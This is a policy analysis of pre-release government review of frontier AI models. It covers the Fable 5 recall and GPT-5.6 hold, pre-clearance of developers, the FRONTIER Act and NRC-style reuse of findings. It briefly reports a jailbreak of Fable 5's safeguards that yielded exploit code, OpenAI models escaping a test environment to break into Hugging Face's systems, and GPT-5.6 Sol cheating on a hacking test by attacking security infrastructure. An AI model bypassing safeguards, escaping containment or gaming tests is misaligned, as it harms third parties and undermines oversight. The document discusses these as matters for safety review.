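The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit the flaw. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

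Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the next two and a half weeks. The company reviewed the Amazon report with the government and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

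On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, which according to GovCon Wire were those that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

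Lawyers have questioned the directive. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the two models themselves, although export rules normally apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the directive a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier releases. But it supported a legal power to block unsafe models if the process was transparent and grounded in technical facts.

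The suspension was a recall, closer to an order to shut down a running plant than to a licensing review, so its 18 days are not a review time in the sense used for reactors. Customers lost a model they may already have built into their work, with no time to prepare, rather than waiting longer for a new one. The 18 days also include the time Anthropic spent building the classifier. Anthropic does not say how long that took, so the government's own checks could have taken much less time.

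A review before release would not have ruled out a recall. The government had already helped test this model for weeks, and outside researchers can find a new bypass at any time. But if the official is right that the government had doubts before 9 June, a power to delay the launch might have let the two sides settle some of them without taking the model away from anyone.

### Effects on customers and rivals

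Anthropic's two statements include no figure for lost customers or revenue, and OpenAI's launch announcement includes no estimate of what the hold cost, so the best available evidence is indirect.

From 26 June until 1 July, the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. The best model still on general release, by Epoch AI's scores, was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, so the public lost less than a point of overall capability, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic customers who stayed with the company lost more, because its next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 157.7. That is 4.8 points below Fable 5, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. These customers had a good reason to switch to OpenAI, but it is unclear how many did.

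The hold on GPT-5.6 probably affected customers' bills more than the capabilities available to them. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so anyone who would have switched to it on 26 June paid twice as much for another 13 days.

The earlier example of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue gives a rough scale for the developers' losses, though it is not an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic. That company would lose about $180 million a month, which comes to about $80 million over 13 days and $110 million over 18 days. The 18-day figure is probably too low for a recall, because it leaves out customers who lose trust in the product and move elsewhere.

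Chinese rivals gained a little. GLM-5.2 was for a time the best-ranked available model on one coding leaderboard. Moonshot also released Kimi K3 on 16 July, seven days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Without the hold, the gap would have been 20 days.

The holds do not seem to have slowed the next releases much. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6 became generally available, which equals the company's median interval between models that beat its previous best score. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, 23 days after Fable 5 returned. This is weak evidence, because each company had probably started work on its next model well before June.

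The suspension may have had a larger effect on how companies behaved. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed to the June request partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI did not give this as a reason. Still, after the directive, any developer thinking of refusing a voluntary review had to consider the risk of a sudden recall.

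### The August framework and the autumn releases

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August, but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers complained that they could not see it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Center for American Progress article, also by Conner, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

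Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. A range of officials would take part in each review, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed records of who used it.

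Axios does not specify whose employees the limit covers. If it applies to the developer's staff, it would partly answer the objection that a company could keep using a dangerous model internally while the public waited. It would also make the review a greater burden on the developer, whose engineers could do less with the model for up to a month.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. This makes the tests more relevant, since a developer can change a model substantially in the last weeks before release. But it leaves less time for the review to overlap with the developer's own work. If a company submits a model only when it is ready to launch, a 30-day review delays the launch by 30 days.

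GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the voluntary approach. In early August OpenAI announced it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. It slowed the model's development and told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI still planned to ask government agencies for an evaluation.

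The review took place before the release on 3 September. Altman called it a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had not asked for any changes, according to The Next Web (2026). If the review began only after OpenAI's August announcement, it took less than four weeks.

The government's work may not have delayed Astra at all. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The government could do its work during that time. OpenAI's own delay seems to have been longer than the 13 days it objected to in June, although OpenAI chose this one and could plan around it.

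The framework's threshold for covered models is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the other autumn models, including Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met it. Google's release pace would have strained a 30-day review. Its four Gemini 4 models came out about 16 days apart, so if all four were covered, the government would have had about two of them under review at any time.

### Feasible review times

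The next table shows how much the length of each case depends on where the count starts.

| Model | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI first shows it to the government, late May | General release, 9 July | About six weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, 26 June | General release, 9 July | 13 days |
| Mythos 5 | Directive, 12 June | Return for some US organisations, 26 June | 14 days |
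| Fable 5 | Directive, 12 June | Controls lifted, 30 June | 18 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI plans to request a review, early August | First release, 3 September | Under four weeks |

These cases show that the US government can test a finished frontier model, reach a decision and clear it for release in a few weeks. The fastest reactor permit of 2026, for Clinch River, took 14 months, more than 30 times as long as the 13-day hold on GPT-5.6. The 13 days exclude a month of earlier contact, but the NRC's figures also exclude pre-application talks, which often last years.

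By the measures in the previous section, delays of this length are a handicap but are far too short to make a model obsolete. Models gain about half a point on Epoch's index in 13 days and 0.7 points in 18. Each hold used up a tenth or less of a six-month lead over Chinese developers. But if the lead is only 50 days, as one comparison suggested, an 18-day hold uses up more than a third of it, and a developer would have good reason to complain.

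A permanent regulator might be slower or faster than the government was in the two June cases. Both had the attention of the White House and a cabinet secretary, and both companies could assign plenty of staff to them. A smaller developer with an ordinary application might wait much longer. But the government was improvising in June, and a regulator with established tests could save some of that time.

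Anthropic, The Decoder and Axios don't say which tests CAISI ran, how many people worked on them or what result would have led to a refusal, so it is hard to judge how thorough the reviews were. The NRC, by contrast, publishes its safety evaluations, and an independent committee comments on them. If 50 people had worked throughout the 13-day hold, they would have put in about 2,600 hours, based on the NRC's figure for productive time. A reactor design certification takes an average of 179,395 hours. Staff hours are a crude measure for AI, where much of the testing is automatic, but the difference is large enough that a review as deep as the NRC's is implausible in 13 days.

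According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that good, the technical case for withdrawing the model from everyone looks weak. The government may have had other evidence, or it may have wanted the commitments that Anthropic made in exchange. Either way, some of the 18 days may have been spent negotiating.

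Later evidence suggests there was more to learn about GPT-5.6. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, giving a model a very hard hacking task that it could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards, so the result does not show how Sol behaves for customers. But a safety review should look for this sort of tendency, and CAISI probably did not have the test when it cleared the model. A longer hold would have helped only if someone had thought of the test in time.

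## Approving developers in advance instead of each model

If a regulator has to review every new frontier model, its workload grows with the number of releases. Under developer pre-clearance, the regulator would mostly review the company instead. It would approve a developer's safety practices in advance, and the developer could release models without further approval as long as those models stayed within agreed limits. A company that releases a model every month or two could avoid most of the waiting. But the public would have to rely on the company's own tests, because no official would have examined the models.

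### How clearance would work

No US agency clears AI developers in this way, so the details have to come from proposals and from other industries. The developer would start by submitting its safety framework, which lists the capabilities it considers dangerous, the test results that would show a model has them, and the safeguards it would then add. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill now before Congress, has a useful list of what a framework should cover, including how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The developer would also have to show that it has the staff and computing power to run its tests, and hand over its record of past incidents.

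The regulator, or a private auditor licensed by the regulator, would then check that the company does what it wrote. It could pick a model the company has already released, repeat some of the tests and compare the results. It should also look for missing tests. *Certified Safe* describes a liquid strep drug that killed more than 100 people in 1937. Its maker had tested it for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity.

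Clearance would cover only certain models, and a reasonable range would be those that stay below the framework's danger thresholds, use the approved safeguards and run on the developer's own servers. The developer would test each one, file the results and release the model a day or two later.

Some models would still need individual review. A test result at or near a danger threshold would trigger a review. So would a riskier form of release, such as publishing the weights or removing safeguards, as Anthropic did for selected users of Mythos 5. A serious incident with an earlier model should also trigger one. The FRONTIER Act has a similar idea, the "substantial modification", which can include releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it for the first time.

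Clearance would have to expire fairly soon, perhaps after a year, because a framework written for one generation of models may not suit the next. If a developer broke its commitments, the regulator could withdraw the clearance and review each of the developer's new models. Models already on the market could stay there unless they were dangerous themselves.

### A developer with four models in a year

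Suppose a cleared developer finishes models in January, April, July and October. An individual review takes 30 days and starts when the model is otherwise ready for release. A model covered by the clearance waits two days while the regulator checks that the filing is complete. The July model crosses the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, so it needs an individual review.

The October model will probably cross the same threshold, since it should be more capable than the July one. If it does, it will also need a full review unless the regulator approves the new safeguards in July and extends the clearance to later models that use them. In that case, the October model can be released after two days.

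| Model | Delay with separate reviews | Delay if clearance is extended after July | Delay if it is not extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| April | 30 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| July | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| October | 30 days | 2 days | 30 days |
| Total | 120 days | 36 days | 64 days |

Clearance removes 70% of the total delay if the regulator extends it, and just under half if it doesn't. In the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion in revenue, suppose the profit from one large new model is instead split evenly among these four models. Each month's delay to one model then costs about $46 million, so saving 84 days is worth about $125 million a year.

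Clearance saves much less time if individual reviews already overlap with the developer's testing. If each review adds only a one-week final check, four separate reviews add 28 days in total, and clearance cuts that to 13.

Clearance also helps less with a slow regulator than the drop in total delay suggests. With 18-month reviews, the total would drop from 72 months to about 33, but almost all of the remaining delay would fall on the developer's two best models. The January and April models would avoid nearly all of the delay. The July model would still be 18 months late, and the October model would wait 15 months for the July review to end and the clearance to be extended.

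Advance approval would reduce the regulator's workload by less than it would reduce the developer's wait. Ten reviewers spend about 1,200 hours on a 30-day review, so four reviews take about 4,900 hours. If the same team spent two months a year checking the company and then reviewed the July model, it would need about 3,700 hours.

Approving developers in advance would probably not have prevented the hold on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, because the government was worried about the model's hacking ability. It would mainly help with the many releases that raise no new concern.

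### The FDA's precertification pilot

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a version of this for medical software. In 2017 it picked nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche, for a precertification pilot. The FDA planned to judge each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what it called a proactive culture. A company that did well could sell lower-risk software with a shorter review or none.

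The FDA never put the approach into practice beyond a pilot. In its final report, published in September 2022, it concluded that doing so would require new legislation. Existing law required the agency to judge devices, not companies, so firms in the pilot still had to take their products through the usual routes. Three months later, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power to approve a plan for future changes to a particular device.

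An AI regulator could avoid the legal problem, since licensing frontier models would require a new law anyway and Congress could include pre-clearance in it. The lack of evidence is more worrying. Pre-clearance depends on companies with good practices reliably making safe software, and the pilot involved too few companies and products to establish whether they do.

### Boeing's work for the FAA

Aviation has a longer record and a much worse failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers do part of its certification work through units of their own employees, whom they pay but who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA relies on the manufacturer's judgement, much as it would under full pre-clearance, but still certifies each type of aircraft.

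Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people in total.

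An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. A House committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents from Boeing's certification unit reported undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the members of such units and made manufacturers disclose more about systems like MCAS. Congress kept delegation, as an expert committee advising the Transportation Department had recommended.

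*Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process "remarkably successful" because American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024. The record is impressive, but it excludes both 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

The failure most relevant to AI is that a late change did not trigger a proper second review. AI developers also change models in the last weeks before release, and a pre-approved developer would decide for itself whether a change mattered. The regulator should therefore be able to see the raw test results and try the final model itself.

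The FAA's later treatment of Boeing shows how a regulator can adjust its trust in stages. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks. An AI regulator could similarly review every second model from a developer that had lost its clearance.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

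The FRONTIER Act is the current US proposal closest to pre-clearance. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with several cosponsors. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and all later training, so an update like Fable 5.2 would not be exempt just because its developer started from an older model.

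A developer's duties depend on its size. Any frontier developer must publish a report on a new model, including its risk assessments, before or at release. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of its compliance with that framework. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines "large" as over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A "very large" developer has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

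A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO's task is wider than the annual audit, because it must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of the developer's models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. It may examine internal records and systems, and its work covers models the company uses only internally.

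The IVO must report at least every six months. OpenAI would release about five models in that time at its median pace for 2025–26. The bill partly deals with this by requiring an extra report within seven days if the IVO decides that its earlier conclusions no longer hold. The developer and the IVO then have three weeks to exchange responses and send them to the government. The government could receive the full set of responses 28 days after the IVO's decision, with the model on sale throughout.

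If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of that decision, not counting the time spent investigating beforehand. Separately, the developer must report a serious incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours.

The Secretary can respond with an emergency order that halts or limits the model's release, its further development or the company's own use of it. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and it can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding that the risk is still imminent.

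A provisional order could easily have covered Fable 5's 18-day suspension. The bill would also make these orders the government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another directive like June's harder to issue, though officials could still try to justify one on other grounds.

These powers fall well short of clearance before release because, as Sexton points out, neither an IVO nor the government has to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Unless the Secretary intervened, a developer could publish its report and launch the model the same day, even if its IVO had just found its safeguards inadequate. The bill would therefore add no waiting time to an ordinary release. To turn it into pre-clearance, Congress would have to make release depend on a recent favourable IVO report and require individual reviews for models outside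 the agreed limits.

Even the audits would take a while to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing IVOs, although White House review and public comment alone can take longer. Very large developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. If everything went to plan, that hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

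The Commerce Department might also lack the staff. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would run the system. The bill creates the position of Under Secretary for AI Security in its list of definitions. It lets the office charge developers only registration fees and authorises no other money.

The bill is still some way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits.

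Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

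### Dangerous models, friendly auditors and incumbents

A careful company can still produce a dangerous model. Anthropic had extensive outside help testing Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the government still learned of a way around them within days. A defender of clearance can reply that the developer would still test every model and that a worrying result would trigger an individual review. The regulator could also test a random sample of the other models to discourage developers from understating their results.

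That reply does not cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but individual reviews miss those too. The government's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, probably did not include the test that later exposed its tendency to cheat. Clearance adds risk when a developer misses or hides a problem that an outside reviewer would have caught. The 737 MAX suggests that this risk is real, and it is the best argument for keeping the clearance limits narrow.

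Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them, and Sexton warns that IVOs could become "rubber stamps". *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors say it would apply to only a "handful" of companies. An IVO might therefore have one or two clients and be very reluctant to lose one. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will start too late without truly independent checks and records made at the time.

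Supporters expect competition among private auditors to help. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department, and that the department can limit itself to setting standards and handling emergencies. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants competing auditors who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But competition can also reward lenient auditors when clients choose who audits them.

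The bill does give auditors some reason to be strict. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But a licensed IVO could not be sued over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. For the annual audit, the bill bans payment that depends on the result, but for IVOs it leaves conflicts of interest to later rules. A simple improvement would be for the regulator to assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund financed by every very large developer. That would remove most of the incentive to please the client, though auditors might still hope for a later job with the developer.

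Clearance could favour incumbents because they already have safety teams and a record to show. It also saves reviewing work only for developers with at least three releases a year, because in the example above, checking a company takes about as many hours as two individual reviews. Under the earlier assumptions about fees and paperwork, the annual check would cost about $2.1 million. That is about a tenth of annual revenue for a developer with $20 million and 0.01% for one with $20 billion.

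The best reply is to make clearance optional and limit individual reviews to 30 days for every company. Lower fees for small companies, like the NRC's, would also help. The FDA had planned a lower level of precertification for companies with a limited track record, and an AI regulator could offer newcomers a similar clearance for their less capable models. Newcomers would still wait longer than established rivals for some releases, but a 30-day wait is unlikely to keep a good competitor out of the market.

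The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach and places the fewest duties on the smallest developers. This protects newcomers, but it also lets a company with $4 billion in revenue release the most dangerous model in the world without hiring an IVO.

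## Standard templates and the reuse of earlier findings

Developer pre-clearance removes some reviews altogether, and a regulator can shorten the rest by not deciding the same question twice. The NRC has done this for decades, and its two reviews for Kairos Power, which is developing molten-salt-cooled reactors, give a rough idea of how much work it can save. An AI regulator could copy much of the method, but the effects of further training on a model are harder to trace than those of a change to a reactor's pipes.

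### How the NRC reuses its work

The NRC's main template is its Standard Review Plan, first issued in 1975. This manual lists, topic by topic, what the staff should check in an application and what they will accept as meeting the regulations. Applicants don't have to follow it, but according to a 2018 draft revision of its introduction (*Standard Review Plan*), they must identify every difference between their plant and the plan's criteria and explain why each alternative is acceptable. Reviewers can then concentrate on the differences. They may also do less work on a design that matches or resembles one they have already evaluated.

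According to the NRC's *General Information on Topical Reports*, a topical report settles one technical question for many plants. For example, a company might submit its method for predicting how nuclear fuel performs. The NRC staff review the method once and attach any conditions. Later applicants can cite the approved version, and the staff then only need to check that the new plant meets the conditions.

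Design certification does the same for a whole reactor. For combined licences, the NRC also uses reference applications. The first plant with a given design gets a full review, and the staff's decisions apply to later plants that copy it. When the agency looked back at its experience with Part 52, people often named this approach as a success, although the reviews had taken longer than expected.

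A plant is harder to copy if its design changes during construction. NRC staff expected later AP1000 plants to copy Vogtle 3 and 4, but Westinghouse had not yet put the changes made at Vogtle into a design document that those applicants could use. The National Academies suggest building a demonstration plant under Part 50, correcting the problems that construction reveals, and only then applying for a certification.

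### Kairos Power's two Hermes permits

Hermes 1 is a small test reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that will produce heat but no electricity and could run for up to four years. Hermes 2 is two similar reactors next door, which will share a turbine and could run for up to 11 years. The NRC issued construction permits for Hermes 1 in December 2023 and Hermes 2 in November 2024.

| | Hermes 1 | Hermes 2 |
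|---|---|---|
| Planned safety review | 21 months | 14 months |
| Actual safety review | 18 months | 10 months |
| Resources used, compared with the NRC's estimate | 6% less | 43% less |
| Acceptance to permit | About 25 months | 14 months |

The 43% saving is relative to the NRC's estimate for Hermes 2, not to Hermes 1. The staff presumably expected to reuse some work when they planned 14 months instead of 21, so the saving compared with Hermes 1 may be larger. In July 2024 the NRC (2024) put the figure at about 60%. That may have covered only the safety review, but the agency doesn't explain why the two figures differ.

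The NRC doesn't give the percentage of the first review it reused, but an email to its advisory committee, *Preliminary Chapter of Hermes 2 SE to ACRS* (Santos, 2024), describes the method. According to the email, large portions of the two safety reports were identical. Kairos printed new or changed text in blue, listed what it had deleted, and identified which of its earlier answers still applied. The staff compared the two reports section by section. If the changes were minor, they mostly adopted their earlier findings by reference. If there were a few significant changes, they evaluated those and adopted their earlier findings for the rest. They reviewed a section from the beginning if it was entirely new or had several significant changes.

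The only change for the fuel was that the staff relied on a newer accident analysis, which gave the same results. The shutdown system was also the same, but the staff had to confirm that the two reactors would not share one. Hermes 2 also has a loop of molten salt that carries heat towards the turbine. Hermes 1 has nothing like it, so the staff reviewed that loop from scratch.

They also asked whether the new equipment could cause an accident worse than those they had already analysed. They could not rule this out for a leaking or burst tube in the superheater, where the salt loop makes steam for the turbine. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2024) explains that the final design and test data for this event did not exist yet. The commissioners allowed construction anyway, but Kairos must resolve the question before it gets an operating licence. Kairos had deliberately made the worst accident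 assumed for Hermes 1 severe enough to cover all the others, and it still covered Hermes 2.

Reuse also helped with the environmental review. The staff prepared a shorter environmental assessment for Hermes 2 instead of a full impact statement, because the first project's effects had been small and the second was on the same site. This required an exemption from the NRC's rules.

Some of the gain may have other causes. Kairos had been talking to the NRC since 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulators conclude Hermes safety review*. Dorman (2023), in *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, lists 11 topical reports that the company submitted, eight of which the Hermes 1 application cited. A Kairos representative told an NRC meeting that this early work was "not cheap". The Breakthrough Institute's *A Milestone for Clean Energy and the NRC* points to the value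 of keeping the same core review team as a company moves from one design to the next. Nobody formally challenged either application. The commissioners held the Hermes 2 hearing in writing, but that came after the staff's ten-month review.

The NRC's results for other reviews help separate these causes. The staff finished Kemmerer nine months early without a previous version to copy, so beating a schedule is weak evidence of reuse. Resource use is better evidence. The other four completed civilian reactor reviews on the NRC's list used between 6% and 13% less than estimated, far short of 43%, and reuse probably explains most of that gap. But Hermes is close to a best case for reuse. Both applications involved the same company, site, fuel and coolant, and the company filed the second a month after the staff finished reviewing the first design. NuScale's US460 also followed an earlier design,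 but its review used only 8% less than estimated.

### Data from the Energy and War Departments

On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that extends reuse to findings by other agencies. The Department of Energy and the Department of War (the new name for the Department of Defense) can authorise demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. A company that later wants to sell the same design commercially can now cite that authorisation, and the test data behind it, as evidence that the reactor's safety features work.

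The NRC already accepted two other ways for a new type of reactor to show this, and the rule adds a third. The applicant must identify which NRC requirements the earlier authorisation satisfies, and show that the commercial plant still meets the requirements wherever its design, site, hazards or safety assumptions differ from the demonstration. The developer of a reactor tested in a remote desert could therefore reuse its fuel data for a plant near a city, but would need a new analysis of how an accident would affect people nearby.

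The rule follows the executive order of May 2025, which also called for the NRC to consider only new risks, not those the other departments had already addressed. The final rule leaves the NRC more independence than that. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026), the agency received 136 comments and then clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement.

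Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule "is not a shortcut" and that NRC reviews could be stricter on the effects of severe accidents and natural disasters. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, replied that the NRC must not simply copy other agencies' decisions, because its own procedures are "far more rigorous and transparent". These points can both be true, since test data are worth reusing whoever collected them, but a judgement that a reactor is safe enough depends on the standard the other agency applied.

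In November the NRC added guidance to help companies plan demonstrations so that it can use more of the results later. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026), the guidance is voluntary and covers only selected areas of safety. An AI regulator could similarly use tests by CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute if it knew which model version they had tested and with which safeguards.

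### The AI counterparts

AI developers already produce some of the necessary documents. When they release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Each company chooses its own tests and format, so a regulator would struggle to compare two cards or see what had changed since the last one.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is closer to a standard application. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a model report for each of their most advanced models. The report covers how the model works and behaves, the company's assessment of the risks, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead with the release.

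The code also allows limited reuse of earlier findings. A company can skip the usual independent testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. This could help with the cheaper models that companies often release, but an update that makes a model more capable would usually not qualify.

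Shared test suites could serve the same purpose as topical reports. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running the same tests on different models. A regulator could check once that a hacking test measures what it is supposed to, and every developer could then use it without defending the method again.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for railways and offshore oil platforms. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for a developer that wants to show its model is not capable enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk.

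In the first of the argument's four main steps, the developer lists the ways the model could cause serious harm, such as helping an unskilled criminal break into a hospital's network. The developer claims that the list leaves out nothing important and supports this mostly with expert analysis. For each danger, the developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice network. It has to argue that a model that can't do these tasks couldn't help much with the attack.

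Next, the developer describes the test conditions, including the tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how hard the testers tried to bring out its best performance. If real criminals would have better tools than the testers, a low score is weak evidence of safety. Finally, the developer reports the results. If the model fails the tasks under realistic conditions, the developer can conclude that the risk is acceptable, provided the earlier steps hold.

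A case like this makes it easier to see which claims a new finding affects. Suppose Anthropic had submitted one for Claude Fable 5. The model was too capable for an argument based on inability, so the case would have depended on safeguards. The Amazon researchers' bypass would have undermined the claim that the safeguards blocked dangerous requests, but not the claims about who could steal the model or how Anthropic would respond to an incident. Anthropic could have replaced the undermined part with evidence about its new classifier.

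### A delta review for an updated model

Suppose a regulator has approved a model, and four months later its developer trains it further to improve its coding. The base model, safeguards and form of release stay the same. The developer submits the old safety case with the changes marked, as Kairos did, and the regulator does a delta review, which covers only the changes.

| Earlier finding | Treatment | Reason |
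|---|---|---|
| Protection of the weights, incident reporting | Carries over | The company's procedures are the same |
| Data used in pre-training | Carries over | The base model is the same, though the new training data need checking |
| List of dangers, validity of the tests | Carries over after a short check | Both are recent, but better coding may open new routes to harm |
| Filter on users' requests | Carries over after a short check | It is a separate system that the developer has not changed |
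| Filter on the model's answers | Rerun | The filter is unchanged, but the answers it has to judge may differ |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Rerun | Further training can weaken it |
| Hacking and biology ability | Rerun | The training may have raised both |
| Tendency to cheat or deceive | Rerun | Training can change it by accident |

The regulator could save more time by borrowing the idea of a deliberately severe worst case. In the first review, it could test whether the safeguards would still be adequate for a model somewhat better at hacking than the approved one. If the updated model stayed below that level, and the filters and refusals still worked, the regulator wouldn't need to reconsider how much protection was enough.

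The events that trigger an individual review under pre-clearance, such as publishing the weights or a serious incident, should require a full review here too. So should giving the model much more freedom to act on its own, a large change in behaviour that the developer can't explain, or a new base model, since few findings about the old model's behaviour would apply to it.

The regulator should compare each update with the last model that had a full review, not with the one just before it. If a model is updated every two months, six updates add up to a full year's progress, usually 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each update adds only about 2.3 points, which might look too small to matter on its own.

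The saving depends on how much of a review consists of testing the model. Suppose testing takes up half of the 1,200 hours in a 30-day review. The delta review repeats all the testing and confirms that the other findings still hold in a tenth of the time they originally took. It takes 660 hours, a saving of 45%. If testing takes up 80% of the hours instead, the saving falls to 18%. These shares are guesses, but they show why an AI regulator might save less than the NRC did with Hermes, where most of the design stayed the same.

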